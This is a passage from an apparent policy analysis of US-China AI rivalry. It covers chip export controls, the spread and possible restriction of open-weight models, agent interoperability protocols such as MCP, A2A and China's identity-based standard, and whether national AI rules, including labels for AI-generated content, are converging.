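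Analysts cited by Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) think China is probably still five to ten years from producing its own chip design software or the most advanced lithography machines. So the export controls have probably slowed Chinese AI so far, and they have probably also sped up the growth of Huawei and its suppliers. It is hard to say by how much, because Beijing had already been subsidising chipmakers for years before 2022.

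Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how the United States uses the time. A piece in Just Security argues that controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads, because developers on every continent are now improving published models.

### How far Chinese models have spread

The best download counts come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), which studied Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models made up about 17% of downloads and American developers' about 16%. Downloads are a rough measure of how widely models spread between countries, since one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times and some of the users are in China.

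Usage data is more informative. OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, found that Chinese open models handled about 1% of its text in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging 13% over the period. By June 2026, García-Herrero and Martens had used its rankings to describe DeepSeek as rapidly becoming one of the most popular models in the world. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who shop around, so Chinese models probably have a smaller share among ordinary businesses.

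Price explains much of this. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose models based on what they can afford, what they can get access to, and how much control they keep. But not every national project starts from a Chinese model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, counts six built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones.

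Governments have found it easier to restrict apps than models. Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app because it sent users' data to China, and Italy's regulator stopped DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. The Atlantic Council points out that such measures don't affect an open model that a company runs on its own machine, because no data leaves the machine.

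It would matter less that nobody can stop models from spreading if the ones that spread were second-rate. Estimates of how far they trail the best models vary. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's best models trailed the American frontier by several months or more. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* describes another hearing, where a witness said the usual estimate had once been about seven months. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) cites an Epoch AI analysis that put the best open-weight models only about three months behind the best closed ones on average.

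A lag of a few months matters little to a hospital that wants help with paperwork, but it may matter a great deal to an intelligence agency looking for flaws in a rival's software. The lag also differs by task. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters was the largest open-weight model yet. Govrin reports in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* that K3 narrowly beat Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building web pages.

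### Publishing weights is a decision

García-Herrero is right that nobody can recall published weights, but developers can withhold future models. If the best open model is three months behind the frontier and developers stop publishing, it will be about fifteen months behind a year later, unless people outside the leading companies improve it. The model layer therefore stays porous only if developers keep releasing new models.

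Meta was once the main source of open-weight models for national projects, but it recently judged a new model unsuitable for open release in its current form. If Meta keeps withholding its models, many of those projects will have to use models from other developers.

If one company stops publishing open models, it needn't matter much. Suppose ten developers could each publish a model close to the frontier, and each independently has an 80% chance of deciding against it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so at least one would very probably still publish. But if one government makes the decision for most of them, the chance of no release could be close to 80%.

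China's government has taken a step in that direction. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates the thresholds. A model would need an export licence if it meets any one of these:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
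- It ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public tests at the time of export.

Kimi K3 would exceed the second threshold, but the draft exempts technology that is already public. A successor of the same size would need a licence, though for now the ministry says it would grant one almost on request. Its spokesperson says in iFeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licensing and that the government wants to encourage openness.

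Developers have kept publishing models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download within a week of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). MiniMax, which made Humain's Arabic model, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered some of its models for open release and overseas licensing, a step the announcement already requires.

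China has not closed its models, but it is building the means to do so quickly. Even if licences are granted automatically, officials can tighten the approval process. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) predicts that the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to stay freely downloadable. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

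Yicai's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that, under the draft, installing a restricted model on machines overseas counts as an export, but offering it to foreigners through an API, app or website doesn't. Commercial pressure also favors selling access, since Chinese developers' income abroad has not kept up with the growth in use, and free downloads earn them nothing.

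Beijing's draft would therefore give it some control over weights without restricting online access. Washington's new rule affects online access instead, by making it harder for a Chinese company to rent the American chips it might use to serve customers in Jakarta or São Paulo. If both governments tighten their rules, foreigners could find the newest Chinese models difficult to obtain by either route, and the model layer would be much less porous than García-Herrero expects.

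The US government could also act against Chinese model weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether Chinese developers are "using stolen materials", according to CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026), and the administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese models. Cai Cuihong, a Fudan professor and deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, told the Chinese news site Guancha that more pressure on Chinese models would bring about the outcome Washington fears. American companies are also divided. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August urges the United States to build a strong open ecosystem of its own.

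Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could carry out a ban on open-weight models. A ban could have a large effect even though it would be hard to enforce against a student with a laptop, because banks, hospitals and cloud companies generally obey the law.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also withhold its strongest model from the public. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but gave only selected organisations access, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. This also limits distillation, since nobody can train on the outputs of a model they can't query. If the leading companies do this regularly, the models that spread will be copies of the previous year's best, and the gap between what a few companies have and what everyone can download will grow.

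Events in 2026 suggest that withholding a model delays competitors by months rather than years. Mythos worried officials in Beijing and led Chinese companies to work on their own versions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the US restricting Fable 5 in June. Elon Musk predicted that China would match Fable 5 by early 2027, and Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, replied that it would happen sooner, according to TechDefused's *The US restricted Fable 5 for security reasons*. Tang has an interest in saying so, and Kimi K3's win on a web-design leaderboard doesn't mean it can do everything Fable 5 can.

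### Running a model takes chips

Weights are useless without hardware, and the largest models need a lot of it. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up half a byte, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a user needs at least ten to run the model at all. Ten cost $300,000 at $30,000 each, and serving thousands of people at once takes many more. Humain's Arabic model, with 428 billion parameters, needs at least two H200s on the same assumption.

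Most users of the best open models therefore depend on data centres, which outside China usually contain American chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

Bresnick's point counts against García-Herrero's separation of the layers. Washington could license chips only to buyers who agree not to run Chinese models. Small models would still spread, because they run on ordinary computers, but large ones would lose many of their hosts. The condition would also help Huawei, whose chips would come without it, if Huawei could make enough of them. Chinese models spread as easily as they do partly because the US government has so far not imposed such a condition. The Atlantic Council thinks it is unsettled how export controls apply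 to a Chinese model that is already on a server in Frankfurt or Dallas.

### Whose choice matters most

Chips depend more on deliberate choice than models do, and for most countries Washington makes that choice. A data centre in Malaysia now needs a licence to buy Nvidia's best processors, which it did not need a year ago. Very few people make such decisions. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed its November rule, and a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had not seen this before. Companies also have some influence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, spent years cultivating officials in Washington, Taipei and Beijing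 to keep selling to China.

The US government can divide the hardware layer on its own, but reuniting it would require China's cooperation. In 2025, after the US allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. By May 2026, Nvidia said it had largely conceded the Chinese market to Huawei.

The important decision about models is whether to publish the next one. Until this year, a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, made that decision themselves, and they created most of the porous layer García-Herrero describes. If Beijing adopts its draft, it will have a say in whether each large Chinese model is published. Other countries have little say in either matter, which is why García-Herrero and Dutta, in *The AI cold war needs a nonaligned movement*, want them to pool their efforts. For now, these countries can download the weights that are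 already public and obtain the chips to run them.

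## Whether common protocols can connect rival AI systems

A country with published weights and enough chips can run a model that answers questions. To act for people, the model also needs access to their calendars, banks and shops, and sometimes to other companies' agents. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools suggests steps that the user must then carry out one by one.

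A shared protocol lets two companies connect their products without planning the connection together. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) divides protocols for AI into those that connect an agent to outside information and tools and those that connect agents to each other. Anthropic published the most widely used protocol of the first kind, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol of the second kind, in April 2025.

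### A search for otters and a route to the airport

The announcement of MCP's current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes a sample request to search for "otters". If a user asks an assistant about otters, the whole exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The app that contains the model asks each connected server which tools it offers. A server here is a program that sits in front of a tool, such as a search engine. It replies with each tool's name, purpose and inputs.
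2. The app gives the model this list along with the user's question.
3. The model, which can only produce text, writes that it wants the tool "search" with the input "otters".
4. The app sends this to the server over the ordinary web, adding its own name and the protocol version.
5. The server runs the search and returns the results, which the app passes to the model, and the model writes its answer.

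If a tool needs the user's consent, for example to delete data, the server replies that it requires input, and the app resends the request with the user's answer. The server can process the request without identifying the model that wrote it, so it can work with an American or a Chinese model.

A2A deals with a harder case, where the other side is also an agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) gives the example of a planning agent that needs a toll-free route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport. The planner first fetches the other agent's "card", a file at a fixed address on its owner's website. The card lists what the agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in. The planner then sends its request, and the other agent opens a task, reports whether it is working, waiting for more information or finished, and returns the route. The planner never sees the other agent's model, memory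 or tools. The other agent may reach some of those tools through MCP.

Even agents that share a protocol can fail to connect if they use different versions of it. A2A treats a request that doesn't state a version as version 0.3, so an agent that supports only version 1.0 will reject it. Ghumare says the move to 1.0 in March 2026 made almost everything in the previous year's guides wrong in its details. Someone has to coordinate version changes. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that MCP's maintainers now guarantee at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

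### 1,000 connectors or 70

Without a shared protocol, 20 models and 50 tools need 20 × 50 = 1,000 connectors, one for every pair. With a shared protocol, each model and each tool needs only one, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70. The maker of a new tool writes one connector instead of 20, and the tool works with every model. Developers therefore have a reason to choose whichever protocol others already use, much as people do in Arthur's model.

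Suppose instead that the market splits evenly between two protocols, with 10 models and 25 tools on each. Developers still write only 70 connectors, so the split adds no work at first. But each model can reach only 25 of the 50 tools, so half of the 1,000 possible pairs can't connect. Supporting both protocols everywhere would take 140 connectors, still far fewer than 1,000, so a second protocol is a much smaller burden than a second chip industry.

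The MCP announcement reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits. Downloads are a rough measure, as they are for models. Forkast cites a survey by Stacklok, a software company that sells tools for MCP, in which 41% of software organisations were running MCP in limited or broad production. Stacklok's respondents may be keener on MCP than most because of its business.

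### Who governs MCP and A2A

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. A2A moved there in August 2026 with the support of more than 150 organisations, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in 2025.

Chinese companies have joined as well. Huawei became a Gold member, the second-highest tier, in February 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reports that Alibaba followed in August. Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, followed in October. By then the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members. One of its ten projects, OpenSandbox, came from Alibaba.

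Chinese companies also use the protocols in their products. Huawei has made A2A the standard way for Celia, its phone assistant, to hand tasks to apps. Ant has built an MCP server that lets agents make payments through Alipay, according to Tech Edition's *Chinese tech companies race to expand AI services using new open-standard protocol*.

American companies have more say in the foundation. The eight Platinum members that MEXC lists, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are all American. David Nalley, who wrote *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026), chairs the board and is a director at Amazon Web Services. McCaffrey, one of MCP's core maintainers, works at Microsoft.

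The US government could also make cooperation harder. After the government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, the engineering association IEEE stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then lifted the restriction within days. In 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing American companies to work with Huawei on technical standards. If a future government tightened that rule, Huawei might lose its influence over the protocols, but it could keep using them because the specifications are public.

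### China's own standard

In June 2026, China's standards agency published GB/Z 185-2026, seven documents that define a domestic protocol for agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) says that MCP and A2A don't fully meet the industry's needs and that there is no international consensus on them.

The Chinese standard covers tools and communication between agents, as MCP and A2A do, but it emphasizes identity much more. A registration service checks each agent and gives it a unique code, which the service can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must confirm each other's identity before they interact. A2A has a milder approach, in which an agent's owner can sign its card so that others can check who issued it.

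The documents are only guidance for now. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that officials plan to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. Foreign agents might then need a Chinese code to operate in China. CCTV News' *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 agents had codes by July and that Russian and Arabic translations of the standard would follow the English one.

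It isn't clear that the standard will replace MCP and A2A in China. Huawei helped draft it, according to Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026), while building A2A into its own phones. Chinese engineers have also submitted a draft, *MACP* (2026), to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's main protocols. The draft adds protocols for finding and routing agents but keeps MCP for tools and A2A for direct contact between agents.

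W3C's *Agent Protocol Comparison MCP A2A and ANP* presents another competitor, the Agent Network Protocol, in which an agent reads what others have published and processes sensitive data on its own machine. TelecomLead's *Huawei to Open Source A2A-T Agent-to-Agent Protocol at MWC 2026* (2026) describes A2A-T, Huawei's variant of A2A for telephone networks. Such a variant might stay compatible with the original or gradually diverge from it.

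The US government also sees standards as a source of influence. In February 2026 its standards agency, NIST (2026), started an initiative for interoperable agents that would advance "U.S. leadership". In October NIST became an associate member of the Agentic AI Foundation, alongside Huawei and Alibaba.

### Gateway technologies

If Chinese and American agents end up on different protocols, engineers can still connect them later with what economists call a gateway. In 1988 Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn described how the rotary converter, a machine from around 1890, joined two incompatible electricity systems. It turned alternating current into direct current, so a city wired for direct current could buy power from the new alternating-current stations without replacing its customers' equipment. The industry moved to alternating current gradually, and a few buildings in Manhattan received direct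 current until 2007.

Gateways weaken lock-in because people who choose the smaller network can still reach the larger one's users. In the first numerical example of Arthur's model, technology A takes the whole market once it leads by more than 2 users. If a gateway gives everyone 90% of the benefit of the other technology's users, A needs a lead of more than 20 users.

A gateway between agent protocols mostly rewrites messages. In the evenly split market above, one gateway could restore the 500 missing pairs, so developers would need 71 pieces of software instead of 140. But a gateway can't supply something that only one side has. If China makes its identity codes mandatory, a gateway can put a code in the right place in a message, but only a registration service can issue a valid one. Whoever runs the gateway can also cut off the traffic, and can read it unless the agents encrypt it.

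An agent can also act as its own gateway by reading a website and pressing its buttons as a person would, which requires no special protocol and no help from the site's owner.

### How TCP/IP beat OSI

The internet is the best-known case of rivals sharing a protocol. In the 1970s Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn, funded by the US military, designed TCP/IP to link networks that had different internal designs. It gives each machine an address and sets out how to cut data into packets, send them and put them back together.

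From 1977 the International Organization for Standardization worked on a more ambitious family of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). European governments and large telephone companies backed it, and from 1990 the US government required federal agencies to ask for OSI when buying network equipment. But OSI's committees were slow, and its products were late and expensive. TCP/IP already worked, its specifications were free, and the University of California, Berkeley, included it in a popular operating system. The US government dropped the OSI requirement in 1995.

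*AI Agent Protocol Wars* (2026) treats the success of TCP/IP as a case in which fast adoption by the market beat better technology, but it leaves out government support for TCP/IP. The Defense Department funded the protocol and switched its own network, ARPANET, to it on 1 January 1983. The National Science Foundation then required it on the network it built for universities. Both TCP/IP and its rival therefore had official support, and governments seem to have helped more by paying for a working network than by telling agencies what to buy.

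MCP looks somewhat like TCP/IP because it came early and anyone can use it. China's standard looks more like OSI because a state institute wrote it with more than 70 companies, by the ministry's count. But the Chinese government can require companies to use its standard to do business in China, and it has had more success than OSI's backers in controlling what its people use.

The internet's common protocols have not kept its services open. China blocks Google, Facebook and many foreign news sites, partly by reading the addresses on packets, so its filters rely on the same protocols everyone else uses. Since 2015 a Russian data-localisation law has required companies to store Russians' personal data on servers in Russia, and in 2016 Russia blocked LinkedIn for refusing. Networks in both countries still run on TCP/IP. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese state bodies proposed a replacement, "New IP",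 at the International Telecommunication Union, but Western governments and engineers objected and the union did not adopt it.

### Where the comparison with the internet fails

A country that left TCP/IP would lose most of what the internet offers, because an email address is useless with nobody to write to. But an AI model still works on a computer with no network connection.

Let the value of a system to its user be

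V = a + bn,

where a is what the system is worth alone, n is how many others it can reach and b is the value of reaching each of them. For email, a is zero, so halving n halves the value. Suppose a model is worth 80 alone and 20 more through its connections. Halving the connections then lowers its value from 100 to 90. A government that is nervous about foreign systems may well accept that loss.

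Agents are more like telephones, because most of their value depends on what they can reach. An assistant that can't reach any shops can't buy anything. If it is worth 100 units when fully connected, perhaps only 20 remain when it works alone, and halving its connections removes 40. But users don't value all connections equally. Someone in Chengdu needs WeChat, Alipay and the railway's booking system much more than an American shop. If a government cuts mainly foreign connections, its people may lose little, and two separate networks of agents could last a long time.

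MCP and A2A also belong to a different part of the internet from TCP/IP. Every machine on the internet needs the base protocol, so running a second one is awkward, whereas a second agent protocol is just more software sending messages over the same web. Messaging apps are probably a closer comparison. They have shared the internet for years, yet a WeChat user can't write to someone on WhatsApp. García-Herrero is right that controls never split the internet's base, but that gives little assurance that rival agents will be able to communicate.

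### Refusing the connection

Companies may have reasons to keep agents out even when a connection is technically possible. In December 2025 the Chinese companies ByteDance and ZTE previewed a phone on which ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, operated other companies' apps by imitating the user's taps. Tencent's WeChat blocked it two days later, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Opens WeChat to Handset Makers' AI Assistants* (2026). KrASIA's *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms* reports that Taobao, Alipay and two large banks also restricted it.

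Tencent said Doubao had set off its security controls and broken its rules on automation. Lawfare describes a real danger. The banks couldn't tell the agent's actions from the customer's, which makes fraud easier. Doubao's defenders thought its competitors were protecting their traffic and data. Tencent was developing its own agent at the time. Both explanations are plausible.

By June 2026 Tencent was letting the assistants on Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo phones send WeChat messages and start calls through A2A. The protocol let Tencent admit agents more safely and also decide which ones to admit and for what tasks. All of these companies are Chinese, so the dispute had nothing to do with rivalry between the United States and China.

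In a similar dispute in the United States, Amazon sued Perplexity, an American AI company, in November 2025 because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had asked it to, but Amazon alleged that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent. In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from those accounts, finding that the customers' permission did not replace the need for Amazon's (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)).

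An appeals court lifted the ban in August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court did not count Perplexity as "accessing" Amazon's computers through its agent under the federal law on computer intrusion. The court limited its ruling to the facts then before it, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, so Amazon could still win on other evidence. Meanwhile, Amazon's cloud business supported both MCP and A2A, but helping to write a protocol does not oblige a company to connect with everyone who uses it.

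The law can also forbid a connection that both companies want. A hospital in Paris could use MCP to send a patient's scan to a diagnostic tool in Shanghai, but European privacy law restricts such transfers, and Chinese law limits sending scans the other way. Governments can go further and ban a foreign agent on security grounds, whichever protocol it uses.

A successful connection also doesn't put the two sides under common rules. A2A keeps each agent's workings hidden, which makes it easier for competitors to cooperate. But the hospital in Paris could then receive a diagnosis from an agent abroad without learning what data trained the model or whether anyone had tested it. The protocol doesn't entitle the hospital to demand those tests, or to keep using the service if the agent's owner withdraws it.

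## Whether national AI rules are growing alike

The hospital in Paris could more easily trust a diagnostic agent from another country if that country required much the same tests as France. Researchers have compared official texts to see how far governments agree about AI, and have reached very different conclusions. Aleksei Turobov, at Cambridge, thinks governments increasingly want the same things from AI rules. Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang, in Beijing and Geneva, think the EU, the United States and China aren't regulating the same thing.

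### Agreement on aims in 1,041 documents

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) summarises work on 1,041 policy documents from eight international bodies. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024) covers 714 of them, from the United Nations, NATO, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the OECD, and concludes that these bodies' approaches to AI mostly complement one another. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) adds 327 documents from the African Union, the G20, the Pacific Rim group APEC and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN.

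For these 327, a language model first sorted the material by theme, and the researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They counted a theme as a priority for a body if it came up at least eight times. Ten themes met that threshold in all four bodies, including education, work, climate policy and gender equality.

That is a low bar, because a theme with eight mentions appears in at most eight of the African Union's 99 documents. Some of the ten themes, such as "AI strategy and policy", are almost certain to appear in documents about AI policy. Data governance and AI ethics, which are closer to what a regulator enforces, met the bar in only three of the four bodies.

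Turobov argues that the bodies reached the same priorities separately because they face the same problems, and that their agreement is therefore durable. But the bodies share many members (Indonesia belongs to APEC, ASEAN and the G20), and the G20 drew its 2019 AI principles from the OECD's. Some of the agreement is therefore probably the same governments repeating their positions in different bodies. Most of the documents are also declarations or advice, so they are better evidence of what governments want to discuss than of what they make companies do.

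### What "safety" means in three sets of rules

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied official texts from the EU, the United States and China, including the EU's AI Act. They moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Their score for a pair of terms x and y is

NPMI = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y),

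where P is the share of windows that contain the term or pair. Suppose that of 1,000 windows, 100 contain "safety", 50 contain "health" and 25 contain both. Chance alone would put them together in 5. The score is log₂ 5 / log₂ 40, or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always together.

Guo and Zhang then built a network of linked terms for each government.

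| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | high risk | risk | safety or security (*anquan*) |
| Term best linked to other well-linked terms | conformity assessment | education | generated content |
| Closest term to "safety" | health (0.52) | robustness (0.38) | stability (0.24) |

Guo and Zhang infer that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system whose failures each sector should manage, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability". Governments use the same words for different things, and Guo and Zhang think technical adjustments can't bring those governments' rules into line.

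The evidence is stronger for the EU texts than for the US ones. In the EU texts, "safety" appears in 715 of the 975 windows that contain "health", though this partly reflects a stock phrase of EU law, "health, safety and fundamental rights". In the US texts, the word most closely linked to "safety" is "robustness", which appears in only 15 windows. A single use of a word falls in 15 windows, so the link seems to come from one sentence. The US texts also include Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Some of the contrast between the EU and US texts may come from comparing different kinds of document, because a long statute like the AI Act will be full of procedural terms whatever its drafters think AI is.

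The two findings are compatible as descriptions. Governments can all want AI not to deceive people, while one writes this into product law and another into the duties of online services. The researchers disagree about the implications. Turobov thinks governments could accept one another's rules as they are, whereas Guo and Zhang see no common measure for comparing them. Neither project can show whether laws are growing more alike, because Guo and Zhang have data from only one point in time and most of Turobov's documents are not laws.

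### Functional equivalence

Turobov's hopes depend on functional equivalence, the idea that different rules can give people equivalent protection. One country might make banks test a credit-scoring system for bias before they use it, while another makes them audit it every year. The rules are equivalent if about as few people are unfairly refused credit under one as under the other.

Establishing this requires measuring the refusals, but Turobov and colleagues compare official statements. On bias, for example, they quote APEC on trial schemes, ASEAN on safeguards at deployment and the G20 on representative data, and conclude that "the safety outcome is the same". They also describe the African Union's wish to keep control of its data as equivalent to APEC's wish for data to cross borders freely, because each suits its members. This stretches the idea of equivalence too far, since a company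 can't follow both policies with the same data.

Treating different rules as equivalent works better when someone has the authority to reject the claim. The EU lets personal data flow freely to a foreign country only if that country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to its own. The EU's highest court struck down data-transfer arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020 because American surveillance law did not meet that standard. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, applies the same idea within the EU. The Commission may limit overlapping AI requirements where the EU's product-safety laws already protect people at least as well. Turobov and colleagues want diplomats to make such comparisons between countries, but the diplomats would first need to agree on who decides whether rules are equivalent.

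### One label for three markets

Labelling of AI-generated content is a good test of whether AI rules are growing alike, because the EU, China and California all have laws on it. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* identifies labelling as an area of particular convergence.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Audio, images, video, text | Audio, images, video, text, virtual scenes | Audio, images, video |
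| Who | Makers of AI systems, and people who use them professionally | AI services, platforms and users who post | Makers of systems with over 1 million monthly users, then large platforms |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required, in the file's metadata | Required |
| Visible label | On deepfakes and some text on public matters | On content that could mislead the public | The maker must offer one, and the user decides |
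| Start date | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 for makers, 1 January 2027 for platforms |

The EU gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add hidden marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). This grace period, which has just ended, did not apply to the other duties, such as disclosing deepfakes, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, according to the law firm Cobalt. California's law was due to start in January 2026, but a 2025 amendment moved the start to the day the EU's duties began.

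One image generator could satisfy all three laws, because none of them forbids what another requires. Its maker would put the fields that California requires into every file (the company's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique number) and add a second set of metadata in China's compulsory format. The maker would also need a mark robust enough for the EU, a visible label on every picture and the free detection tool that California requires. This compatibility is a problem for Guo and Zhang's claim, particularly because generated content and its labelling are central to their Chinese network.

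Text is harder to mark because copying a chatbot's answer into an email strips out the metadata. A shared label also doesn't exempt a company from having to register a public chatbot with the Chinese authorities before launching it in China.

The laws are compatible, but they don't give equivalent protection. Suppose someone uses an AI service to make a realistic fake video of a mayor taking a bribe, then posts it online. In Shanghai, the service must normally put a visible label on the video, and the platform must check the file for a hidden label. In Paris, the person who posts the video must disclose that it is fake, but only if they are acting professionally. In Los Angeles, that person can decline the visible label, and until the platforms' duties begin in January, viewers may have to run the video through a detection tool to learn that it is fake.

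The Chinese rules are the strictest here, but they too have a gap, since a user can ask for a file without the visible label as long as the service keeps a record of the request for at least six months. The records and hidden codes also help officials trace who made something, which fits Guo and Zhang's view that China's rules are partly about social order.

### How rules spread

Rules can become more alike without a treaty. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" to describe companies adopting EU rules worldwide because it is easier than running two versions of a product. The AI Act gives companies a reason to consider this. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate* (2026), the Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based, and they can be fined up to €15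 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to mark AI-generated content.

Suppose applying an EU rule worldwide would cost a company 10 cents for each user outside the EU, while a separate version for those users would cost $5 million. With 30 million users outside the EU, applying the rule everywhere costs $3 million, so the company does that. With 100 million, it costs $10 million, so the company keeps two versions. EU rules should therefore have a weak effect outside the EU when they require a visible label, which software can switch on or off by location, and a stronger effect when they govern training, because training a large model twice is expensive.

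A company can also stay out of a market because of its rules. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, reports that Meta delayed launching AI tools in the EU over concerns about regulation. It argues that differing rules hurt small companies most. If compliance costs $500,000 in each of three markets, the total is 15% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 million and 0.1% for one with sales of $1.5 billion.

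The EU has weakened the effect by postponing its own rules, which gives companies less reason to adopt them worldwide. Lawmakers delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)).

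The US government is also trying to keep strict rules from spreading at home. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework that opposes creating a federal AI regulator. The University of Turku post expresses doubt that the order will survive constitutional challenge. If the order does survive, or if Congress overrides the states, California's labelling law could be blocked. American companies would still have to mark content for Europeans, but they would have less reason to mark it for everyone.

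Technical standards can also make national rules more alike. An industry coalition called C2PA publishes a format for recording a file's origin, which companies can use to help meet both the European and Californian laws, although China has its own format. Late standards can also delay a law. The European Union's lawmakers partly blame them for making the AI Act more burdensome than expected, because companies didn't know how to prove that they complied. United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* warns that standards will reflect the priorities of a few actors if the organisations that write them lack broad representation.

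Governments also imitate one another. The Asset's *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* describes a comparison of AI strategies in which Spain's resembles those of Latin American governments, and the World Bank is central to several groups of developing countries. South Korea's AI law, like the EU's, puts extra duties on systems that could do serious harm. It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to BISI's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, so Korea is now ahead of the EU in applying a law of this kind.

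Imitation can also make rules looser. The EU is simplifying its law, and the US has persuaded 35 countries to sign a declaration that favours growth over strict regulation. United Nations University expects some developers to move to places with fewer restrictions, which would put pressure on other governments to relax theirs. Turobov and colleagues argue, however, that regional bodies compete to build skills and attract good investment instead of cutting rules. Their evidence is those bodies' own statements, and few governments would announce that they were lowering standards.

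### One central body or many

Governments could also let an international institution set some of the rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other treaties to compare one central AI body with many overlapping ones.

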